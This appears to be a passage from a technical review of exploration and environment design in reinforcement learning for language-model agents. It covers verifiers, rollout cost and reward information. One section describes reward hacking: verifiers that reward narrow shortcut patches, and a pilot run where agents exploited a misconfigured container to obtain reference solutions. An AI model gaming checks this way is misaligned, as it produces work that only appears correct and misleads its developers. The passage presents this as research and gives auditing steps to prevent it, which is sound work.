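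Such figures are useful only for comparing tasks. At a perplexity of 1.70, a 1,000-token trace has a probability of about 10⁻²³⁰, but the model still solves the problem because a vast number of other texts also lead to the answer. The probability of one solution is therefore a poor guide to the probability of success.

It also helps to know where attempts go wrong. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) separates access failures, in which a model never starts on a workable solution, from execution failures, in which it starts on one but cannot finish. In the study, reinforcement learning on arithmetic problems with several families of solutions made models less likely to enter the alternative families. The largest single drop in likelihood was at the first number they chose. Training did not reduce their ability to complete the remaining arithmetic.

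A developer can apply the same distinction to a base model by supplying the opening actions of a known solution and counting how often the model finishes the task. If it often does, the model can complete the later steps but has trouble reaching them, and hints during training may help it get there. If it never does, the model probably lacks a skill it needs later in the task.

### Agents that settle before looking around

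Access failures are common in agents because pretraining gives them strong habits. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an unfamiliar environment an agent discovers when it has no task. They used three text-based worlds: a household (ALFWorld), a science laboratory (ScienceWorld) and a crafting game (TextCraft). For each, they listed checkpoints, such as places, important objects and things the agent can do with them. The agent could explore for up to 100 steps, and its score was the share of checkpoints it found.

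Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.5% on average and GPT-4.1 found 49.3%. Small open models found far less, and training them with GRPO to complete tasks reduced their coverage further, even as their success on tasks roughly tripled:

| Model | Checkpoints found, before → after training | Task success, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% → 12.6% | 24.9% → 68.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% → 18.8% | 23.4% → 73.9% |

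Part of the drop comes from models stopping early. In ScienceWorld, Qwen2.5-7B explored for 63 steps before training and only 7 afterwards, perhaps because training had taught it to finish quickly. But in ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B explored for longer after training (36 steps, up from 19) and still found slightly fewer checkpoints.

Both models still learned their training tasks despite the narrowing. But in failed episodes, agents with task-only training repeated actions 63% of the time and never recovered from an error. Ye and colleagues then added one exploration rollout for every five task rollouts, rewarding the agent for the checkpoints it found while exploring. Repetition fell to 25%, agents recovered from 20% of errors, and Qwen3-4B's average task success rose from 73.9% to 77.2%. The method requires someone to list in advance what is worth finding, which is harder in a large code repository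 than in a simulated kitchen.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) studied the same tendency in a simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit, in *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*. The agent chooses among buttons with unknown average payouts, pressing one at a time for 50 presses. With ten buttons, Gemma2 models of 9 and 27 billion parameters tried only about 65% of them, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40%. They stopped trying new buttons after about ten presses and kept pressing the best one they had found. The smallest model also tended to copy whichever action appeared most often in its history, even if its payout was low.

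Models do this even when they can work out a better strategy. The researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter model to write out a standard algorithm that favors untried buttons, calculate its values and then act on them. The model identified the right button 87% of the time. When it did, it still pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried in about six cases out of ten, and the one it had just identified in fewer than one in four. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap. A base model's correct description of a strategy is therefore poor evidence that it will try that strategy.

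In this setting, reinforcement learning widened exploration. After 30,000 updates, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 12% more of the buttons, and a bonus for pressing a new one raised the share tried from about 50% to 70%. This probably differs from Ye and colleagues' result because exploring helps within a single bandit game, where an agent that finds a better button can get more reward on every later press. In a familiar household task, an agent can often succeed without exploring, so the reward favours the shortest known route.

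Reasoning before each action can help or hurt. Without it, Schmied and colleagues' models tried only a quarter of the ten buttons. But Zhang and Zhang (2026) found in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds* that agents in ALFWorld chose less varied actions after reasoning, because they had often already settled on one while reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO solved 72.8% of tasks with reasoning and 83.6% without. When trained with PPO, the same model did slightly better with reasoning, so the effect depends on the training method as well as the task.

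### Raising coverage before reinforcement learning

If the base model rarely tries what a task needs, a developer can teach it by example before reinforcement learning. Mid-training continues next-token training on a narrower set of texts close to the target tasks. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce demonstrations, such as successful rollouts from a stronger agent. Both methods let the model learn from successes it did not have to find, which gives reinforcement learning a better starting point.

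Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested how much prior exposure is enough. They trained models of 100 million parameters from scratch on synthetic word problems, which let them control everything the models had seen. Problems with the same arithmetic could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The pretraining data covered one setting thoroughly but included only the simplest problems, with two operations, from another. They then applied the same reinforcement learning to every model, using problems of up to 20 operations drawn equally from both settings.

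When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the skill to it. At 1%, the skill transferred even on the hardest problems, with gains of up to 60% in pass@128. The pretraining data therefore needed to include the basic pieces of the second setting, but not complex solutions in it. The 1% threshold may not apply elsewhere, and in a corpus of 10 billion tokens it is still about 100 million tokens of very simple, uniform text.

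Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning, using problems of 11 to 14 operations for both. On new problems of that length, using most of the computation for mid-training and a little for reinforcement learning gave the best single-attempt accuracy. On problems of 15 to 20 operations, a shorter mid-training followed by more reinforcement learning, which took most of the computation, worked better. The combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these harder problems.

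The two kinds of training can overlap. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model on reasoning puzzles, mixing worked solutions into both the end of pretraining and the whole of reinforcement learning. For the same total computation, this gave higher accuracy and pass@16 than separate stages. Both this study and Zhang and colleagues' used tiny models and puzzles solved in one response, so the best proportions for a large agent on long tasks remain unknown.

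Wu and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on one set of mathematics problems in two ways. With supervised fine-tuning, the number of questions it could solve within 256 attempts stayed the same or grew on all six benchmarks. With DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, that number shrank on four. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved more questions with a single attempt (40.8% against 36.0%), but the fine-tuned model solved more with 256 (66.9% against 55.2%). A model that solves more questions in 256 attempts but fewer in one could be the better starting point for further reinforcement learning, since it has more successes to find, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

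### When imitation narrows behaviour

Demonstrations widen coverage only if they contain the behaviour that the task needs. If experts use a strategy once in a thousand rollouts, there is a 61% chance that it never appears in a set of 500 demonstrations. If it is missing, the model that best fits those demonstrations would give it a probability of zero. A real network would not reach zero, but further training on the same examples pushes it closer. If the developer uses the fine-tuned model as the reference for a KL penalty, the penalty helps to keep the strategy rare.

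Training loss is not a reliable guide to coverage. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that next-token training tends to build good coverage of whatever its data contains, and that coverage can improve faster than the loss suggests. But in the paper's experiments on a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes worsened later in training while the model's overall fit to the data kept improving. The checkpoint with the best fit was not the one most likely to succeed within many attempts. A developer choosing where to start reinforcement learning should therefore save several checkpoints from the warm start, run each one many times on the same held-out tasks, and compare how many tasks each solves at least once.

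## Building environments in which new strategies can be found

A model with good coverage can still fail if its environment rules out the strategy that would work. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment as a set of executable rules that determine which actions exist, how each one changes the state, what the agent then observes, and what signals, such as test results, come back. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting state and a check for success. Developers decide nearly all of this before training begins.

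### What the developer fixes in advance

Take the leap-day repair again, and suppose the program crashes when it adds one year to 29 February, because the resulting date doesn't exist.

If an agent debugging a crash can only search and edit files, it can't reproduce the crash, so every strategy that starts by running the program has zero probability. Adding a command line makes those strategies possible. Removing an action can also help. In *EnvHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) disabled a command for quick in-place edits, so that every edit required a full patch. Their agent then began to search the code more carefully before changing it.

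The agent also has to see what its actions did. If the environment shows only the first 50 lines of test output and the crash report comes last, the agent can run the tests without learning which line failed. It could still find the line by adding print statements, but that takes more turns, and the model may not be in the habit of doing it.

Specific error messages can shorten the search further. An agent that sees "Day is out of range for month" with a line number can go almost directly to the bug, while one that sees only "command failed" has to guess. Similarly, if the combination lock clicked after each correct choice and allowed corrections, a player could open a twenty-step lock in one attempt with at most 20 corrections, instead of about a million attempts.

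Being able to save and restore states helps both the agent and the developer. With version control, the agent can try rewriting the whole date module and go back if that fails. Without it, one bad edit can ruin the rollout, so training will tend to favour small, safe changes. The developer needs at least a reliable reset, because GRPO compares attempts that start from the same point. A snapshot from the middle of a rollout also allows restarts from a partial solution. Live services often allow neither resets nor restarts of this kind because, as Huang and colleagues point out, nobody can undo a sent email or a placed order.

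The verifier determines which strategies count as successes. For example, one year after 29 February 2024 could reasonably be 28 February or 1 March 2025. If the bug report doesn't specify which and the hidden tests accept only 28 February, an agent that chooses 1 March gets a reward of 0 for a sound repair, and training makes that repair less likely. The AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect explains in *Scaling Agentic RL* (2026) that tests taken from real code changes often check details like this, such as the wording of an error message or the name of an internal function.

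### What agents find out about their surroundings

An agent may never collect information that its environment makes available. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) measured this using a method called Task2Quiz. The study used 30 text-game environments and 224 tasks, chosen to cover all the reachable rooms and objects. After attempting the tasks, the agent took a quiz, with 1,967 questions across all the environments. Some questions were about where an object was or how two rooms connected. Others were about hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked, which an agent can learn only by trying to open it.

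Task success predicted quiz scores poorly. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed 34% and answered 59% correctly. GPT-5.1 answered 63% of the location questions correctly but 36% of those on hidden properties. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents are limited more by how little they explore than by poor memory.

The scoring complicates the comparison between models. When an agent never had the chance to learn a fact, the correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that explores little but readily gives that answer can therefore score well, which may account for part of Qwen3-32B's lead. The finding that models are weak on hidden properties is more useful to someone building an environment. A code repository might have a similar hidden property, such as a test command that silently skips a folder. A developer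 who wants agents to discover this can have the command list the tests it skipped.

### Fitting the environment to the agent

Huang and colleagues designed EnvHarness to adapt an existing environment without rewriting it, using a layer of code between the agent and the environment. This layer can alter the starting state, for instance by reproducing the leap-day crash in advance, or the rules of interaction, for instance by refusing a patch until the agent has run the tests. It can also join two tasks into one longer episode. The original verifier still scores the result, so the adapted task keeps any faults in that verifier.

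A language model reads several of the agent's rollouts, diagnoses a weakness, and writes a change to the starting state or rules. It then tests the change on new rollouts and revises or rejects any version that is impossible or too easy. In a trial on 100 household tasks, the agent initially always solved or always failed most of them. The changes raised the share of tasks with a measured success rate between 40% and 60% from 6% to 80%. With groups of eight rollouts, a success rate in that range gives signal coverage of at least 98%. Ten rollouts per task give only a rough estimate of the success rate, but even a task with a true rate of 30% would have 94% coverage.

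Most of the evidence for better performance comes from agents whose weights never changed. Huang and colleagues extracted written advice from rollouts in the adapted environments and gave it to the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 47.7% of tasks without advice, 49.9% with advice from the original environments and 52.6% with advice from the adapted ones. The difference between the last two scores is about as large as the variation between repeated runs with either kind of advice. The reinforcement learning results are mixed. Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO in adapted household environments solved 87.9% of familiar kinds of task, compared with 81.4% when trained in the originals. On unfamiliar kinds, it solved 88.8%, compared with 89.6% when trained in the originals.

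The method also ran out of useful changes. By the third round on software repair, the agent succeeded on every attempt at about a third of the training tasks. Each change meant to make one of these tasks harder either left its success rate unchanged or reduced it to zero.

In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model adjust its own training environment. Qwen3-4B learned to plan collision-free paths for several agents on a grid with holes, writing the whole plan in one response. Between training rounds, it read a breakdown of its failures and chose settings for the program that generated the next 4,000 maps: the mix of sizes, the density of holes and how often one agent had to wait for another. It did not write the tasks itself and could not change the reward.

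All the training maps had two agents. On test maps with three agents, the model produced valid plans 51.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for the same model trained on one randomly chosen configuration. With five agents, the rates were 18.7% and 15.1%. When the untrained base model chose the settings instead, the three-agent rate was 45.2%. The trained model allocated only 5% and then 3% of the training data to the largest maps, and concentrated on sizes it could sometimes solve.

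A single random configuration is a weak baseline, though, and the outcome depended heavily on the prompt. Chen and colleagues tried six combinations of information for the designer and chose the best using the same benchmarks they report results on. When they added full details of the training algorithm to the prompt, the three-agent result fell to 38.8%, below the random configuration's result.

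### Training without resets

Most developers start every task in a fresh session, so an agent can't benefit from its work on the previous one. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) let the conversation and the agent's own files carry over to the next task. If an agent writes a script to run a project's tests during the leap-day repair, it can reuse that script for the next bug.

Reusing a script can also carry over a mistake. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it in later tasks without checking the limit. Across 1,574 runs by three leading models, runs using scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs using scripts that checked they had every record. This is a correlation, since the two kinds of script may have been used on different tasks.

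For training, Froger and colleagues gave Muse Glimmer-30B a saved history of about 100,000 tokens from earlier tasks, many of them failures. The model then attempted six more tasks in a row, and eight independent continuations from the same history formed a group. The reward for each task was 85% its own score and 15% the average score of the tasks after it, so leaving behind a useful file could raise a task's reward. The reward for the last task was based only on its own score.

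The 9,600 training tasks involved email, calendars and similar apps. When the model trained on them separately, its average reward rose from 0.537 to 0.555, or 3%. When it trained on the same tasks in persistent sessions, its average reward rose from 0.232 to 0.443, or 91%. The absolute gain was about 12 times as large in persistent sessions, a smaller contrast than the percentages suggest because that run started lower. The model had little left to learn from the tasks in isolation, and the long history in persistent sessions made them difficult again.

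Froger and colleagues then tested the model on software repair, which this training did not include:

| Training | Solved in fresh sessions | Solved in persistent sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Separate tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Separate tasks, each after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row, no earlier history | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% |

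Nearly all the improvement in persistent sessions came from practising with a long history. Adding the sequence of six tasks raised the score by only 0.7 points, but it cut the amount of text the model wrote by 21–41% across the three test sets. Results in fresh sessions barely changed, so the model mainly learned to cope with accumulated history, not to repair bugs it couldn't repair before.

### More tasks and more kinds of task

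Ready-made tasks are now plentiful. In July 2026, Prime Intellect made about 365,000 of them available through one programming interface, drawing on 23 existing open collections. About 198,000 are software tasks, 137,600 are web research questions and 28,600 are command-line tasks. SWE-smith, which plants bugs in working repositories, supplies 42% of the software tasks, and two collections supply about three-quarters of the research questions. The total also includes benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which developers need to keep out of training if they want to use them as tests.

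Many of the software tasks used for training don't work. Prime Intellect checked tasks by scoring the original code, which should fail, and the code with the reference fix, which should pass. In the Multi-SWE collection, 2,232 of 4,703 training tasks met both conditions. The cleaned version of SWE-rebench-V2 keeps 6,275 of 32,079 tasks, partly because the company dropped all tasks in programming languages whose containers were broken, but the headline total still includes the tasks that were removed.

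Zhang, Kong and colleagues define new tasks as new goals under the same rules, and new environments as ones with different rules. By these definitions, most of this growth is in tasks and much less is in environments. A hundred thousand repair tasks can cover many bugs and programming languages while rewarding the same routine of searching, editing and testing. According to *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even developers who add new environments often keep a single harness, the software that connects the model to its tools.

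There is only thin evidence that variety in training problems helps. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 synthetic problems of four types had a higher pass@10 on coding, and did better on mathematics, than one trained on 25,000 real contest problems. The two training sets differed in source as well as variety, so variety may not explain the gains. *Forge* (2026) compares training on ten kinds of optimisation problem with training on three and presents the result as strong support for diversity, but the difference on unfamiliar tasks was small, with scores of 53.6 for ten kinds and 53.0 for three.

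A small number of well-built environments may be enough for effective training. *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 85 environments with 842 tools and reported better results than projects with about five times as many. Its training requests also left more for the agent to infer than theirs did, which may explain part of the difference. Realism seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes, transferred to other domains better than training on simulated household tasks. Environments that contained more information and required more planning tended to transfer best, though the study covers too few domains to be conclusive.

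### How a faulty verifier redirects exploration

Suppose the only test for the leap-day bug uses 29 February 2024, so a patch that handles just that date will pass. If the base model writes such a patch in 2% of rollouts and a general repair in 0.1%, a group of 32 has a 48% chance of containing the shortcut and a 3% chance of containing the repair. The first accepted rollout will be a shortcut about 95% of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, so training reinforces the shortcut long before a repair appears. Once the shortcut makes up 99% of rollouts, every rollout passes in at least 72% of groups, and those groups give no gradient. The developer may be surprised by the shortcut even though the base model was already producing it before training.

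Under the optimal policy with a KL penalty, shortcuts would remain 20 times as common as repairs. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, explain why actual training can widen the gap. If each task had its own parameters, the logarithm of the ratio between two accepted responses would change at a rate proportional to

(π₁ − π₂)(1 − V),

where π₁ and π₂ are their probabilities and V is the share of responses that pass. The more likely response pulls further ahead until everything passes.

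Real models share parameters across tasks, which can either suppress a shortcut or spread it. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer per problem as well as the right one. Wrong answers initially made up about 13% of accepted answers. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer for each problem, their share fell to 2.5%, because training on the other 63 problems penalised each one. When it accepted the same wrong answer for every problem, the share ended at 16% on average and ranged from 2% to 56% across runs. The verifier made the same number of errors in both cases. In another test, two corrections to the verifier removed the same number of errors but led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

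Rising reward does not show that a verifier is sound. If a verifier goes from accepting 20% of responses to accepting 60%, and the share of accepted responses that are wrong grows from 10% to 80%, reward triples while correct accepted responses fall from 18% to 12% of all responses. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no monitor can reliably detect this from the training record alone. A flawless verifier and a faulty one that gave the same scores would leave identical records, so someone has to check correctness independently.

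Persistent sessions can expose faults that go unnoticed when sessions are reset. In a pilot run that Froger and colleagues excluded from their results, a misconfigured container gave agents a way to obtain the reference solutions. Agents that kept their history learned to exploit the flaw and solved every task from the third onward. It never showed up when each task started afresh.

### Auditing an environment before training

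These checks need little computation compared with a training run:

1. Replay a known solution using only the agent's tools, within the planned turn limit. If this fails, training cannot find that solution either.
2. Run the same actions twice from a reset and compare the observations. Differences that nobody intended suggest that the reset is incomplete.
3. Trigger a few common errors on purpose, and check that the agent receives the full message and that it identifies the cause.
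4. Score the untouched starting state several times. Remove the task if it ever passes.
5. Score the reference solution in fresh containers. Prime Intellect retries failures up to ten times to separate unreliable tests from broken ones.
6. Write at least one correct solution that differs from the reference, and score that too. The reference solution can't reveal tests that are too narrow, because it passes them by construction.
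7. Search the agent's container for test files, expected answers and anything else that could reveal or change the score. Hide them until scoring or, better, score the work in a separate container.
8. Have the base model attempt a sample of tasks, and read the rollouts that pass. Sixty correct ones in a row suggest that fewer than about 5% of accepted rollouts are wrong. Fix errors that recur across tasks first, and repeat this check during training, because the mix of accepted solutions will change.
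9. If sessions will persist, run several tasks in a row and look for files or habits that help with scoring but not with the work.

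## Budgeting the cost of long rollouts

A sound environment helps only if the developer can afford enough attempts in it, and each attempt costs more as the task gets longer.

### What a training step costs

Suppose a training step covers B tasks with G attempts at each. In each of a rollout's H turns, the model writes a tokens at s seconds per token, and the environment takes u seconds to run the resulting command. Then

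time per rollout = H × (a × s + u)

total rollout time = B × G × H × (a × s + u).

The total adds up attempts that run side by side, so it measures how much hardware the step occupies. The elapsed time is shorter.

*Libra* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports turn and token counts from runs of Qwen3-14B on R2E-Gym, a collection of software tasks. One attempt took 8 tool calls and 7,363 tokens, of which 1,029 were tool output. Another took 50 calls and hit the limit of 40,960 tokens, of which 7,809 were tool output. The table counts all tokens except tool output as the model's writing. This slightly overstates how much the model wrote, because the total probably includes the task description.

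| | Short attempt | Long attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Turns (measured) | 8 | 50 |
| Tokens written per turn (from measured totals) | 792 | 663 |
| Seconds per token (assumed) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Tool seconds per turn (assumed) | 2 | 2 |
| Time per rollout | 2.4 minutes | 12.7 minutes |
| Tokens written in a step of 16 tasks × 8 attempts (assumed) | 0.8 million | 4.2 million |
| Total rollout time in that step | 5 hours | 27 hours |

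The actual gap is probably wider, because the time per token rises as the text grows. A GPU stores intermediate results for all the text so far in a KV cache, so longer texts leave room for fewer simultaneous attempts. When Chen and colleagues increased the output length from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens for a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the rollout phase went from 30 seconds to 2,850, a 95-fold increase for 32 times the length. The time to train on the results grew only 3.9-fold. A system that discards the cache between turns does even more work, because it has to reprocess the whole conversation every turn. If the text grows evenly, that adds up to about 26,000 reprocessed tokens for the short attempt and a million for the long one.

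The average rollout time needed for one success grows even faster. An agent with a success rate of p needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once, so the expected time is the time per rollout divided by p. Suppose the agent gets each turn right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. A success then takes an average of 2.8 minutes on the short task and 35 minutes on the long one. If the probability is 0.9, the averages are 5.5 minutes and 41 hours. As with the combination lock, this calculation assumes that the agent can't recover from mistakes.

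Failed attempts can also use the most compute. Chen and colleagues found that failures were concentrated among the longest attempts with the most tool calls. They attribute this to failed tool calls, which lead to repeated diagnosis and retrying, though harder tasks could cause both the failures and the length. Either way, a group in which every attempt fails gives no gradient and tends to use more compute than an average group.

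### Waiting for the slowest attempt

In synchronous training, the model can't update until every rollout in the batch has finished. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *HEDDLE*, therefore write the length of the rollout phase as the largest value, over all attempts, of

queueing time + tokens × time per token × slowdown from sharing a GPU + tool time.

The slow attempts that set this maximum are called stragglers. If 1% of attempts run very long, a batch of 128 has a 72% chance of containing at least one, and a batch of 512 has a 99% chance. So the large groups that improve signal coverage on hard tasks also make a long wait more likely.

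Zhang and colleagues profiled agent rollouts with Verl and SGLang, two open-source tools, and found that the slowest took more than four times as long as the median. For Qwen3 models solving CodeForces programming problems, both token counts and tool times were heavily skewed. In Chen and colleagues' R2E-Gym runs, the longest 10% of rollouts took up over half of total rollout time. In *DORA*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found an even longer tail on mathematics problems, with the longest response 28 times the median length. They calculated from the response lengths that waiting for the longest response would take up 74% to 88.5% of decoding time.

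The speedup from fixing this depends on the share of each training step's time that rollouts take up. Hu and colleagues cite earlier measurements of 50% to 80%. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite figures from 70% to over 90%. However, they measured 49% on their own production-style workload and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. Even instantaneous rollouts would only double the training speed if the share were 50%, or make it five times as fast if the share were 80%.

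### What faster rollouts do to exploration

Some methods speed up rollouts without changing the set of attempts. For example, while one agent waits for its tests to run, the GPU can generate tokens for another. HEDDLE predicts which attempts will run longest, gives them priority and assigns them more GPUs. It revises the prediction after every turn, because attempts at the same task can differ greatly in length. Zhang and colleagues report that HEDDLE achieves up to 2.5 times the rollout throughput of existing systems.

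Asynchronous training goes further by running rollouts and updates at the same time on separate GPUs. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II: ROLL Flash*, derive upper bounds on the time per step for N attempts on K workers. If μ is the average time to generate and train on one attempt and L is the longest generation time, the bounds are

synchronous: N × μ/K + L

asynchronous: N × μ/K + L/(α + 1),

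where α is the number of updates by which an attempt's starting policy may lag behind the current one. A lag of 2 cuts the straggler term to a third. In their mathematics experiments, a limit of 2 was enough for the full speed gain in most configurations.

They also trained agents on software repair and on ALFWorld's household tasks, with a lag limit of 1:

| Setup (each row adds to the one above) | Software repair | ALFWorld |
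|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 10.22 hours | 13.37 hours |
| Other attempts use the GPU during tool calls | 8.32 hours | 8.44 hours |
| Asynchronous training | 6.09 hours | 5.87 hours |
| Spare attempts | 5.65 hours | 4.91 hours |

The headline speed-ups of 1.81 and 2.72 times combine all three changes. Asynchronous training alone contributed a factor of about 1.4 on each task.

The drawback is that the model learns from stale data, produced by an older policy. Training algorithms correct for this by comparing each token's probability under the two policies and limiting the influence of tokens whose probability has changed a lot. These corrections affect long strategies most, because more updates happen while a long attempt is running. In Hu and colleagues' logs, responses that were one update behind had a median length of 1,495 tokens, compared with 1,015 for current ones.

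Moderate staleness seems to do little harm on mathematics problems. Lu and colleagues found accuracy on par with synchronous training at lag limits of 2 and 8. Hu and colleagues report that stale and fresh responses succeed equally often after accounting for problem difficulty, but this is weak evidence. Their main comparison groups problems by success rate and then compares success rates within each group, so it could hardly have found a large difference. It also doesn't test what the model learns from stale responses. Neither result shows how much lag is safe for an agent when one attempt may span many updates.

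With partial rollouts, the system pauses unfinished attempts at each update and continues them under the new weights. This keeps long strategies in the data, but the system has to reprocess the text so far because the new weights invalidate the old cache. For an agent, it also has to keep the environment open. The finished attempt mixes decisions from several policies, and perhaps none of them would have produced the whole sequence.

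DORA avoids this mixing by running several versions of the model at once, so that each attempt finishes under the version that started it. Training begins when enough attempts are complete, and the slow ones join a later batch. On mathematics problems with a 32-billion-parameter model and 128 GPUs, DORA had 2.12 times the throughput of synchronous training but only 1.11 times that of partial rollouts, so partial rollouts achieved most of the speed gain. Over 100 steps, however, DORA's reward stayed close to the synchronous run's, while the reward with partial rollouts ended lower under the same lag limit of 3. A third method, which always trains on the previous policy's rollouts, also ended lower despite a lag of only 1, so lag alone can't explain the lower rewards. In production, with a model of roughly 500 billion parameters, DORA made rollouts up to 6.2 times faster on agent tasks than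 the synchronous system.

The simplest way to avoid waiting for slow rollouts is to launch more attempts than needed and drop those still running once enough have finished. This biases training against long strategies. Suppose an agent tries a quick patch in three-quarters of its attempts and a slow investigation in the rest, and that the investigation succeeds four times as often. If the system launches 12 attempts and keeps the first eight to finish, all eight will be quick patches in 84% of groups. The better strategy would rarely appear in the training data, however often it works.

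Lu and colleagues' use of spare attempts carries this risk. The team launched 153 attempts for every 128 it needed, mainly to guard against slow or broken environments, and saved 7% to 16% of training time. But a rule based on finishing time treats an attempt delayed by a slow server the same as one in which the agent worked for longer.

Hu and colleagues argue that dropped attempts carry the strongest learning signal, which overstates their evidence. They found that rewards varied most on problems with success rates between 25% and 75%, but that is true of any pass-or-fail reward. Responses to these problems were only about 30% longer than responses to the easiest ones. The longest responses came from the hardest problems, where reward variance was less than half as large. Dropping long attempts clearly discards useful data, but not necessarily the most useful. A developer can estimate what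 is lost by letting a sample of the dropped attempts finish and comparing their success rate with that of the kept attempts.

Gholipour and colleagues define efficiency as the resources needed to reach a chosen level of performance, so higher throughput alone doesn't make exploration more efficient. A system that doubles the speed of each step but needs three times as many steps is less efficient, because it takes 50% longer overall. Only 12 of the 80 methods they compared were reported to both run faster and need fewer rollouts to learn.

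### How much information a reward carries

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord compares how much information a model can learn per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ord estimates that a model in pretraining can learn at most 16 bits from each token, and about 3 bits once it predicts text well. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit for the entire rollout. If each attempt takes a million tokens, which Ord considers reasonable for difficult agent tasks, the most a model can learn per token is roughly a millionth of what it can learn in pretraining.

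The reward carries a full bit only when the agent succeeds half the time. At a success rate of p, the average is

−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p).

The last column of the table applies this to the long attempt above, in which the model wrote about 33,000 tokens:

| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Rollouts per bit | Tokens written per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 33,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.286 | 3.5 | 116,000 |
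| 0.001 | 0.011 | 88 | 2.9 million |

A rare success provides a lot of information (10 bits at a success rate of 0.001), but each of the many failures before it provides almost none. Identifying the right sequence for the twenty-step combination lock takes 20 bits, and a random attempt yields about 0.00002 bits on average, so the search takes roughly a million attempts, which matches the earlier result. A model that makes the right choice nine times in ten at each step lacks only about 3 of the 20 bits, and each of its attempts yields half a bit.

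This helps explain why training works even though the signal carries so little information. If pretraining has already supplied most of what a task requires, a few useful bits can improve performance a lot. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) froze Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained only 13 added parameters, which total 208 bits. Training them with GRPO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 76% to 91%. Supervised fine-tuning of the same number of parameters reached only 83%.

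Morris and colleagues argue that fine-tuning pushes a model to reproduce every detail of a worked solution, including incidental wording, while a reward picks out the features associated with success. Most of the information in pretraining data is also irrelevant to any particular task. Ord concedes this, giving the exact wording of a hasty internet comment as an example of information with little value. The comparison with fine-tuning is imperfect because the worked solutions did not come from the model itself, and Morris and colleagues note that results might differ if they had.

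The 15-point gain may also partly reflect the format of the answers. Under a different setup in the same paper, the model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training. But across six mathematics benchmarks in that setup, training only 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion. Morris and colleagues also suggest that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining, in which case they would need less change.

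Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* supports the same view with a different model, Llama-3.1-8B. The company trained it on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts each, so the rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. Training an add-on with 3 million parameters worked as well as training the whole model. This result is consistent with the bit count, but it shows only that the add-on was large enough, not that a shortage of bits limited learning.

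The ceiling depends on the design of the reward. *sft v rl* (2025) collects several researchers' replies to the one-bit argument. Susan Zhang points out that the limit comes from giving a single pass-or-fail score, so rewards within a rollout could provide more information. Rishabh Agarwal adds that a one-in-a-million success should change the weights more than a common one. GRPO does this only up to a point, because the group size caps the advantage of a lone success, however rare.

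Agents also get new information from error messages and test results, not only from the reward. The update leaves out this text, but reinforcing the actions that followed it can still store some of the information in it. The limit of one bit per rollout therefore applies to the score, and not strictly to everything the model can learn.

Ord suspects that the thin signal will limit how broadly models learn more than how well they learn the tasks they train on. Ord's companion paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's published charts that raising a score on competition mathematics from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times as much computation for reinforcement learning, or 100 times as much when the model answers. The difference fits the information argument, but charts of a few models from one company can't show that a lack of information caused it.

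The bit count doesn't measure how useful each bit is, so it can't predict how much a training run will improve an agent. It is more helpful for comparing ways to use a budget. Raising the success rate from 0.001 to 0.05 yields about 25 times as much information per rollout, a larger factor than any speed-up these systems achieved.

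## Setting turn limits and managing the context window

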